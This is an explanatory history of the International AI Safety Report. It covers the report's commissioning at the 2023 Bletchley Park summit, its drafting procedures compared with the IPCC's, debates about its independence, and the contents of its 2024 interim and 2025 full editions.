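# How the International AI Safety Report was commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023, and what became of it

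## How the report was proposed and agreed in October and November 2023

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a group of researchers writes it with advice from experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The British government announced it as the "State of the Science" report on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

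About 150 people came to the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Ministers and heads of government met company executives, academics and campaigners on the estate near London where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the confirmed attendees, along with the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

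The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined as AI models that could do many kinds of task and were at least as capable as the best ones then in existence. In November 2023 that meant GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and whatever came after it. The organisers concentrated on the dangers that people would misuse such models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and that humans would lose control of them. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mostly to other forums.

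On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including both the United States and China. They resolved to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Declaration does not mention a report. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week later that it was a communiqué and created no formal obligations (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

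The model for the report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 to publish periodic assessments of climate science. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors review published research to work out what is and is not known. Hemmadi (2023), in *Montreal’s Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, mentioned reports that resource industries and the countries that host them had lobbied to soften the IPCC's conclusions.

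### An IPCC for AI

Several people had already asked for such a body. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 that AI needed something similar to the IPCC. The Peninsula reported that she wanted it to include scientists, technology companies and independent experts.

Five weeks later, on 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in the Financial Times. Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection, and Schmidt had led Google from 2001 to 2011. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) argued that lawmakers did not understand what they were about to regulate. They addressed the proposal to the coming summit. Computer scientists and researchers, not diplomats or political appointees, would staff and lead the panel, and would regularly assess the state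 of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. The panel would not do primary research or propose policies, because a more active role would bring conflicts of interest. Companies would report to it, at first voluntarily.

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, took up the idea on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks, and that any understanding they reached would have to keep up with the technology (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He named the IPCC as his inspiration and said he would propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, "to publish a State of AI Science report".

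The next day the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a fuller version of the Suleyman and Schmidt plan. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president at the time. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a permanent organisation with stable funding that would leave its analysis independent. It would develop benchmarks where none existed, but would have no regulatory power. Under the heading of impartiality, they also said it should protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing details with it.

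None of these documents shows that the newspaper article led Downing Street to propose the report, though the order of the dates may suggest it. Sunak credited only the IPCC. Clifford did the same before the MPs, and mentioned von der Leyen's call only to say that she had welcomed the report as in line with it. A week is a short time to prepare a proposal for some thirty governments, so officials may well have started on theirs before 19 October. The people involved may also have talked in private. The Carnegie text was published the day after the speech, so the published version could not have prompted it.

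The UK also offered much less than Suleyman and his co-authors wanted. Sunak had described a panel and a report, rather than the institution with its own funding that they had described.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech that it was unclear whether Britain could lead internationally on AI, or whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to convene the summit. Still, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, gave Sunak credit for trying, and said the gamble would have paid off if in three years the UK was at the forefront of an IPCC-style network.

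Sunak announced the agreement at Bletchley Park on 2 November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said, "Today, at this summit, the whole international community has agreed." He added that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Bengio would chair "the inaugural report", which implies that there would be more than one.

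### The statement of 2 November

The formal text is shorter and more careful than the speech. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) is a statement by the chair of the summit, meaning the UK as host, not Bengio. It opens by recording that the countries represented "have agreed to support the development of an international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and then sets limits for the report.

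The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, "rather than producing new material". This approach, which the IPCC also uses, made a short timetable conceivable, but it limited the report to what researchers had already chosen to study and publish.

The report would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations" but would help to inform domestic and international policy. Governments that disagreed about regulation, such as those of the US, the EU and China, could therefore support it without conceding anything.

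The report was to be published before the next summit, a small virtual meeting that South Korea would co-host within six months. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether a document that 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford said the UK had pushed for a gap of six months instead of twelve for that reason. He expected the next generation of models in the summer of 2024 and hoped the report would describe the state of the science just before their release.

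The UK agreed to set up a secretariat to support Bengio and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries. Clifford expected the secretariat to be a small team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He told MPs that it would "physically type the report" while the panel supplied the science. This differs slightly from the statement, under which leading academics would support Bengio and the panel would advise.

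The UK presented the report as supporting the work of the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The report's analysis would inform the UN's new advisory body on AI. Clifford said Britain had not waited for the UN because such processes "traditionally take a long time".

The statement includes no budget, no procedure for governments to approve the report's text, and no commitment to a second edition. However, one of its stated aims is to "sustain" a shared understanding as capabilities increase, which would be hard to do with a single report.

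### Supported, commissioned or mandated

According to the statement, the countries agreed to support a report, and the UK "has commissioned" Bengio to chair it. In its summary of the whole summit, published the same day, the UK government separated these roles more clearly, writing that DSIT had done the commissioning and the countries had "welcomed the UK's initiative". Elsewhere, though, the summary gives the countries a slightly larger role, describing digital ministers as "pleased to commit to working together" on the report.

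Almost at once, people began to conflate the UK's appointment of Bengio with the countries' agreement on the report. The UK government's press release of 2 November, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), says the countries agreed that Bengio "will lead delivery" of the report. Clifford told MPs that the ministers of all 28 countries had agreed "to produce" it. Bengio was exact at the time, saying in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement from Mila, his research institute in Montréal, that he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government".

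Bengio later described the report's origin differently. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post that followed the interim edition of May 2024, he wrote of "an international mandate following up from a resolution taken by 30 countries", together with representatives of the EU and the UN. According to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the nations at the summit mandated the report. The UK government has given both accounts. It wrote on its page for the interim report that it had commissioned the work, but in a press release of the same month it presented the report as "part of the landmark Bletchley Declaration". That overstates the link, although the statement of 2 November does tie the report to the Declaration's commitment to a shared scientific understanding. On its page for the 2025 edition, the government went further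 and wrote that 30 nations had agreed at Bletchley to build that understanding through the report. This conflates the Declaration with the statement, which dates from a different day.

The text of 2 November did not give the report a mandate in the strict sense of an instruction from states to a body that then acts on their authority. It contained no resolution. The host issued the statement, which used the word "support" for the other countries' role. According to Sunak, they also promised to nominate experts, a real but modest contribution. "Mandate" has some basis in the looser sense of political backing, because governments that agree on little else about AI consented to the exercise and to taking part. A government could withdraw that backing without breaking any legal obligation.

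The list attached to the statement has 29 countries and the EU, one country more than the Declaration, because it includes Mexico. The total is thirty countries only if the EU is counted as one, and Bengio counted the EU separately.

China is on both lists. Yet Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that China did not attend the second day, and described that day as a set of meetings among a small group of countries "with shared values". Bell asked Clifford about the discrepancy, and he said that the second day had two tracks. Sunak chaired one on testing AI models, which was only for like-minded countries and companies. The Secretary of State chaired the other, to which ministers from all 28 countries were invited, and its main product was the State of the Science report. Clifford said China "participated fully" in that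 track, though not in the day's public events. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from Sunak's session, does not name China as a participant, which is consistent with Clifford's account. Clifford represented the host, but his explanation accounts for both the press report and the list, and it is probably right.

### The people, and the choice of Bengio

Sunak proposed and announced the report. DSIT commissioned it under its Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, who had opened formal preparations for the summit in September and who chaired the ministerial track. Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, informed Parliament on 9 November in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He wrote that the countries had welcomed a British initiative and, separately, that the UK had commissioned Bengio.

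In its press release, the UK government said Bengio was "uniquely placed to lead this work" because he was the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila and an adviser to both the UK and the UN. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was one of a handful of researchers who laid the foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. At the time he was Mila's scientific director, a professor at the Université de Montréal, a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and co-chair of the Canadian government's advisory council on AI.

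Officials gave MPs a more practical account. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, said the government "got to know" Bengio through the advisory board of its AI taskforce, which became the UK's AI Safety Institute. The investor Ian Hogarth had chaired the taskforce for about six months. Clifford called it an achievement "to persuade" Bengio, and said they wanted him partly because he saw the urgency and felt able to commit to finishing something by the next summit. Neither man mentioned a competition or another candidate in those answers. The choice was Britain's, and it looks like the department approached someone it already knew and trusted, which is a normal way to fill such a post quickly.

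Bengio also campaigned publicly on AI risk, which later drew objections to him as Chair. In a London interview with the Canadian news site The Logic the day after the announcement, he called for a licensing regime that would require companies to show that their systems were safe, though his report could not recommend one. He planned to draw on specialists in ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social sciences as well as AI. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, asked about the lobbying that the IPCC had reportedly faced. Bengio said he worried about similar pressure, but thought the six-month deadline might leave less room for interference.

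## Who decides what the report says

On 1 February 2024, while Donelan was in Montréal for talks with Bengio at Mila, the UK government announced the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, published the rules for the report and renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. According to the government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the practice of bodies such as the IPCC inspired the rules. However, the report and the IPCC have very different rules about who settles the text.

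### What each body can do

The UK government's 2024 principles and procedures for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* concentrate power in the Chair, Bengio, in 33 short paragraphs. He makes the final decisions on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version".

The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior advisers, who guide the writers. Both groups get public credit as contributors. They can argue with the Chair, but under the procedures they have no vote to overrule him.

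The Expert Advisory Panel advises the Chair on the content and comments on drafts. Its members do not write the report, pick the writers or approve the result. Bengio said in the press release that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing", but the procedures only give them a role in reviewing the report. The government also expected the members to promote the findings in their own countries.

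The Secretariat's job is formally administrative, but some of it comes close to editing. It advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers and on making the report suitable for policymakers. It also forms and convenes the panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Clifford had expected the Secretariat to type the report, but the procedures gave the drafting to the writing group.

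The principles for the report's content are mostly standard for a scientific review. The report should draw on experts "across a breadth of views", show where they agree, and explain where and why they disagree. It should disclose its sources and its contributors' interests. It may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast for journals.

None of the procedures' 33 paragraphs covers how to choose or replace a Chair. The procedures applied only to the two versions of the report due in 2024, and the government was supposed to review them before any further report. In July 2025, the change log on the government's page for the procedures recorded a new list of panel members but no new procedures.

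### From draft to print

The panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with Bengio as chair. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) recalled that panel members commented first on the scope and later on the full draft.

After the meetings, the Chair and the Secretariat try to get the panel's members to reach consensus on the content. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did so in May 2024.

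A government's nominee can therefore put an objection on the record but cannot hold up publication. The rules require the Chair to seek consensus, but the report can be published without it. Even if a report prints no dissent, some members may not have endorsed all of it, since a member who disliked a passage could choose not to object.

### The first panel

The panel had 32 seats, one each for 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The press release referred to 32 prominent figures, but two seats were empty on the day of the announcement. ArnoldIT's *An International AI Panel* (2024), a post on a technology blog, reproduced the list with Kenya and the Philippines "awaiting nomination". By May both countries had filled their seats, Kenya with an interim member.

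Governments could nominate whom they liked, and their choices included academics, officials and executives. China chose Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Brazil, Chile, India and South Korea sent university researchers. The United States chose Saif Khan, an official who advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical and emerging technologies. Britain sent its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and the United Arab Emirates sent an analyst from its prime minister's office. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico chose José Ramón López Portillo, the chairman and co-founder of the company Q Element. Roughly half of the panel worked for governments, state agencies or intergovernmental bodies, going by the job titles on the UK government's membership list for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced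 AI Safety* (2024).

Gill Jolly, the chief science adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, has been on the panel from the start. But the UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), does not include New Zealand among the countries represented at Bletchley Park, and neither does the list attached to the statement of 2 November. The procedures describe the panel as coming from the nations "present" there, and Landi (2024), in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*, wrote that the 30 nations had attended. The membership list instead says "invited", the only one of these descriptions that fits, assuming New Zealand was invited and did not attend. Its nomination was still consistent with the November statement, in which the UK government had said that the panel would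 include "other partner countries".

### How the IPCC does it

Sunak had named the IPCC as his inspiration, but at the IPCC governments are involved from beginning to end. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes the process in *Governmental Approval*. Governments first decide whether to have a report, then approve its outline. The authors draft on their own, and governments comment on the second draft. Finally, delegates meet the authors, usually for a week, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line.

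When delegations object to a sentence, the authors propose another wording. If that fails, those who disagree meet in a smaller group and bring a compromise back to the full session. When no compromise is possible, the IPCC can note the disagreement in the summary or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

Governments approve only the summary of an IPCC report line by line. They "accept" the much longer full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). The authors attend the approval session partly to make sure no change to the summary contradicts the full report.

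The most obvious advantage of the AI report's procedure is speed. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School, puts the whole IPCC process at five to seven years. Bengio's group had about six months for the interim edition. Government approval explains only part of that gap. The approval session takes a week, or two when it is online, and the rest of the time goes on scoping, drafting and reviewing a far larger assessment. Still, the AI report had to be ready for a summit on a fixed date, and line-by-line negotiation that included the United States and China could easily have made it late.

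The Chair's control over the wording also protects the text. De Pryck describes governments trying to weaken IPCC summaries with caveats and vague terms. During the approval of a 2014 summary, several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income group and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both touched on ongoing negotiations. Some authors complained afterwards that it had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the later summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. Authors can resist such changes. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative. De Pryck also found that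 most government comments made the summaries clearer.

In return, the IPCC gets commitment from governments. Its former chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Once governments have approved a summary, they are not expected to dispute it in other negotiations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on similar work, traces the IPCC's credibility back further, to governments' role in selecting experts and setting the scope. In Bengio's process, governments nominate advisers but do not choose the writers, and they have never had to endorse any of the text.

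Even at the IPCC, line-by-line approval does not bind a government that changes its mind. In 2018 the United States went along with the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. The process does make such a change visible, whereas a country can leave the AI report's panel without repudiating anything. The United States is missing from the list of nominating countries in the 2026 edition.

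The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation may be a closer match for the AI report than the IPCC. Its member governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them, according to Pouget and colleagues. UN General Assembly resolutions give the committee's reports some of the standing that the IPCC's reports get from government approval, and the AI report has had no equivalent. Pouget and colleagues doubted that any one process could be fast, scientifically independent and politically accepted at once, and proposed two separate reports. Participants in a later workshop ran into the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that protecting an assessment body from pressure while keeping the legitimacy of broad participation is "at least as much a political design problem" as a technical one.

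The IPCC is also more open about its reviews. According to a second IPCC factsheet (2024), IPCC authors answer every review comment on the first two drafts in writing, for later publication. The AI report's procedures do not require this, so an outsider cannot trace what a panel member asked for or whether the writers agreed. This may matter more than the lack of a government veto to anyone judging the report's independence.

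### Is the report independent?

Each full edition describes the report as the work of independent experts. Written out as an argument, the claim looks something like this:

1. The people who write the report have full discretion over its content.
2. Governments advise on the text but do not decide it.
3. The report recommends no policies, so its writers have no political programme to defend.
4. **Therefore** the report gives the experts' own judgement of the science, not the position of any government.

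According to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the experts writing it, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". Under the procedures, however, Bengio alone has final authority as Chair, and the writers have as much discretion as he leaves them. The difference would show only in a serious dispute, but it makes the choice of Chair very important, and the UK made that choice. Pouget and colleagues listed among the report's limitations that the UK had set the procedures "unilaterally" and given the Chair full editorial control. But they called such limitations inevitable in a new and urgent project, and one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, was also in the writing group.

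The host also supplies most of the staff. Of the ten people the January 2025 edition lists in the Secretariat, eight are from the UK AI Safety Institute, which is part of DSIT, and two are from Mila. They collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits, so they have chances to influence the text beyond any formal powers they hold.

The Crown also owns the report, and the first two editions carry numbers in DSIT's research series. The government could not easily suppress a published edition, because it releases the report under its Open Government Licence, which allows anyone to copy and adapt it. Ownership would matter more if ministers disliked a draft before publication, and the procedures do not cover that case.

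Bengio says he asked for independence and got it. In his foreword to the interim report, he wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed the scientists "should have complete independence". He has an interest in saying so, but the written rules support him, since they give DSIT no right to change the text. He also had some leverage, because the government had used his name to promote the report and would have been badly embarrassed if he had resigned over a minister's edits.

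**Governments advise on the report but cannot veto it.** Many of the advisers are officials. By January 2025, Britain's member of the panel that reviewed the report was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser in DSIT, the department that commissioned it. Officials can still influence the report. De Pryck found that IPCC authors sometimes censor themselves to avoid a government's red lines, and a Chair who wants thirty countries to keep taking part has a reason to do the same.

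But the pressure ought to be weaker here than at the IPCC. An IPCC delegation can withhold approval until a sentence changes, while a member of Bengio's panel who fails to persuade him can only ask for a printed objection. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) both say that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Its role was larger in 2024, when it helped to shape the scope. Even so, this premise is probably the strongest.

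The argument also leaves out companies. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, which is about the separate panel that the UN created in 2025, treats independence from states and independence from industry as different things. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet Kitano of Sony and López Portillo of Q Element were on the report's panel throughout, because their governments had nominated them. Neither company was a leading developer of frontier AI, so the conflict was slight, but the procedures would have let a government nominate someone from a company that was.

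The governments set the rule that the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio wrote on his blog that the interim report made none, "as requested". The rule therefore limits the writers' discretion as much as it shows their independence.

A report can also favour a policy without recommending one. In its conclusion, the interim report uses the precautionary principle to argue that agreeing on AI's risks and spending resources on them is urgent. It names no law or regulator, but a government that rejected the principle would not consider this argument neutral. The choice of subject has a similar effect. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that a report only about the risks of advanced AI could seem to make those risks the world's top priority, and could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology.

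### Bengio as Chair

The remaining objection is to the Chair himself. Bengio had argued publicly for regulation before he began writing the report, and he continued to do so afterwards. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay he wrote about seven months into the job, mentions his paper on the multilateral governance of laboratories building human-level AI, the time he had spent on catastrophic risks, and the "powerful lobbies" against regulation. A reader who thinks those risks are exaggerated could reasonably ask why someone with that record should pick the writers and settle their disputes.

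One reply is that it would have been hard to find a Chair who knew the subject well enough and had no opinions about it. Bengio's views were at least public, so readers could take them into account. He has also tried to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when he said that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Making that distinction is courteous, but it is not much of a safeguard because the same person does both jobs.

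Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, appointed people who disagree about extreme risks. The senior advisers to the interim report included Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such risks. Narayanan was still an adviser in 2026. His collaborator Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton according to Princeton SPIA, joined the writing group for the January 2025 edition and stayed for the next. Kapoor's appointment is stronger evidence that sceptics had a say in the report, because writers draft the text and advisers only comment on it.

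Being on the list doesn't mean that either man agreed with every page. The contributors to both the interim and the January 2025 editions stated that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The two men's presence does make it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp. But Bengio chose them, and if a later Chair wanted a more uniform group, the principle about "a breadth of views" would be the only obstacle.

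## The interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Seventy-five experts had contributed to it over about six months. Bengio called it interim because a full version was to follow before the next summit, in France. That version came out on 29 January 2025.

### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

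The report's name changed more than its subject. The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, and the interim edition was published as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. In January 2025 that title became the subtitle of the International AI Safety Report. Officials had already been using the shorter name for months, including in the UK government's press release for the interim edition, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, and in a statement that world leaders agreed at Seoul. The new title probably just made the name already in use official.

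The countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to support a report on frontier AI. The interim report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It gives three reasons for this limit: general-purpose AI had advanced fastest, researchers had studied its risks less, and there was little time. The report excludes narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, but acknowledges that narrow AI could cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice. It also leaves autonomous weapons to other forums.

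The move away from the term "frontier AI" was a smaller change than it looks. Like the Bletchley summit, the interim report concentrated on versatile systems that matched the best of the day, which in May 2024 meant GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Its definition also covered some models that few people would have called frontier AI, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Governments mostly kept the old term. The UK government's web page for the full report still describes the report's purpose as understanding "frontier AI risks".

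The range of risks grew much more. Bengio and the writers covered bias and mass automation, which the summit had mostly left aside. They also covered privacy, copyright, the environment, the dominance of a few companies, and the gap between the countries that develop AI and the rest. The statement of November 2023 allowed this because it did not list which risks of frontier AI the report should cover.

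The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 mentioned the benefits of AI but did not assess them. It acknowledged that sensible policy has to weigh benefits as well as risks, and that readers would have to look elsewhere for an assessment of the benefits. The interim report had given lack of time as a reason for focusing on general-purpose AI. The January 2025 report no longer gave that reason but kept the same focus. It left the scope of later reports open, and the 2026 edition adopted a narrower one.

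### What the experts agreed on

The main disagreement in the interim report was about how fast AI would improve. Developers had made most of their recent progress by "scaling", which means training models with more computing power and data. The experts disagreed about whether more scaling and some refinement of existing methods would fix problems like unreliability, or whether that would take new breakthroughs. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

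The second disagreement, about extreme risks, partly follows from the first. According to the report, researchers disputed how likely AI was to cause large-scale unemployment, help with hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control. The report attributed much of this dispute to different expectations about how fast AI would progress, what societies would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work.

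Experts broadly agreed that the AI of May 2024 was not capable enough for society to lose control of it, and that understanding how these models work should be a priority. Most also agreed that the models could write short computer programs but could not reliably avoid false statements. These judgements are mostly about the present, and the experts agreed on little about the future except which questions were in dispute.

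A forecast that ranges from slow to extremely rapid progress rules out almost nothing, so it would have given a minister little help in deciding how urgently to prepare. The wide range reflects the state of the science rather than a failure of the procedure.

The experts disagreed, and a single middle estimate would have hidden that. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out in August that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategic interests.

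Journalists also noticed the disagreement among experts. Computer Weekly titled its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The Logic's *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and summarized it as concluding that the field is moving very fast in an unclear direction.

### Ireland's dissent

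The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views". It has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as undetermined, but he worried that the language could leave readers thinking the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

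The second entry lists Seoighe's requests for future editions. He wanted them to assess what generative AI was doing to education, democratic processes and the supply of information, from a social as well as a technical point of view. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes, and to explain how human rights assessments, carried out before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, can reduce risks. He called the absence of these assessments "a significant omission".

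Seoighe's complaint about tone does not dispute any of the report's findings, so it would be hard to settle by redrafting a sentence or two. His request about regulation is in some tension with the ban on policy recommendations, although the report could describe what regulators do without recommending it. His point about human rights assessments seems the strongest, because they are a way of finding risks early and the report already had a section on assessing risk.

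Nobody else on the panel recorded a differing view. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, said in the UK government's press release that he was glad to see his "major suggestions" incorporated "at different levels", but he did not say what the suggestions were. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, called the report the most comprehensive and balanced view to date. Favourable comments were to be expected, since the government chose which ones to publish.

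The January 2025 edition moved somewhat closer to Seoighe's position on tone. Its contributors added that AI is helpful most of the time and in most applications, and they warned that uncertainty about its future "can evoke fatalism". They also dropped the interim report's appeal to the precautionary principle from their conclusion. John McDermid, a senior adviser, had recommended the interim report particularly to people who wanted to apply that principle. Seoighe may have prompted some of these changes, but it is hard to tell because no replies to panel members were published. The full report still has no section on human rights assessments.

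Seoighe stayed on the panel. In *‘The stakes are high’*, a Silicon Republic article about the full report, he defended the report's focus on risks. He said the point was to ask "what can go wrong?" and let policymakers decide on the rules.

### Bengio's own list

Bengio wrote in a note added to the interim report that it had left out many important issues, or covered them only briefly, because of the short deadline. He wanted the next edition to draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and give more concise assessments of the evidence. He also wanted it to define more clearly which kinds of AI it covered, and to discuss in more depth the environment and the "AI Divide" that keeps people in much of the world from sharing equally in AI's benefits.

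Bengio was less sure about having kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, because they had made most of the recent progress in AI and also researched its risks. The interim report already relied on that research, and marked references from AI companies with an asterisk. Outside comments had come from a handful of organisations, all based in the UK. He therefore invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full report.

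The full report addresses much of this list. It is far longer than the interim report, with its conclusion on page 214 instead of page 83. The section on the environment grew from a page or two to about eleven, and the section on the AI divide grew from about one page to four. But the AI divide section covers the divide in research and development, which is narrower than the unequal enjoyment of benefits that Bengio had described. The wider subject would have been difficult to cover properly because benefits were outside the report's scope.

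### The full report

Ninety-six experts contributed to the January 2025 edition. The panel gained a 33rd member, Jerry Sheehan of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose work includes AI policy.

Of these people, only the 33 panel members were nominated by the countries and international organisations, but the publicity overstated the governments' part in choosing the rest. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* rounded the total up to 100 and described them all as "put forward by" the countries and international organisations. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gave the right number but also called them all nominees.

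The January 2025 report lists 19 reviewers from civil society and 14 from industry. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the African developer Lelapa AI. OpenAI is not on the list. The civil society reviewers included the Royal Society, RAND and the Israel Democracy Institute, and were a much less British group than the one that commented on the interim report.

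On its web page for the report by Bengio and colleagues, the government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also calls the reviewers' input valuable and says the Chair and writers included it "where needed". Both statements can be true only if "influence" means something like control, because reviewers who get a sentence changed have influenced the content, which is the purpose of a review. It would be more defensible to say that companies could comment and the writers could ignore them. Publishing the reviewers' names helps, but without their comments readers can't tell what Meta, for example, asked for in the new section on open-weight models.

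Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes for anyone to download. Meta was one of the best-known companies releasing them. The interim report had mentioned the debate about these models but did not examine it. The full report explained that publishing the weights helps outside researchers find flaws, but that a developer cannot recall the copies or make sure they all get safety updates. It also reported a new "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk that already exists from closed models and other technologies. Experts who accept this standard could still disagree about whether a particular company should release its weights.

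On some other subjects, the evidence had changed in eight months. The interim report had found no strong evidence that existing AI could help people make biological weapons. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". Experts still agreed that existing AI could not escape human control, but they still disagreed about whether future AI might.

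The full report has no "Differing views" section. A dissent could still have gone in a footnote, but no one was given a page for it, as Seoighe had been. Perhaps the longer timetable and wider review satisfied everyone, or perhaps members with doubts did not think a formal objection was worthwhile.

### Overtaken before publication

In a May 2024 press release, the UK government said it expected the final report by the end of the year and promised it in time for the French summit. The report was published four weeks into 2025, before the summit.

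The full report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before its release. In that time OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 scored at a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

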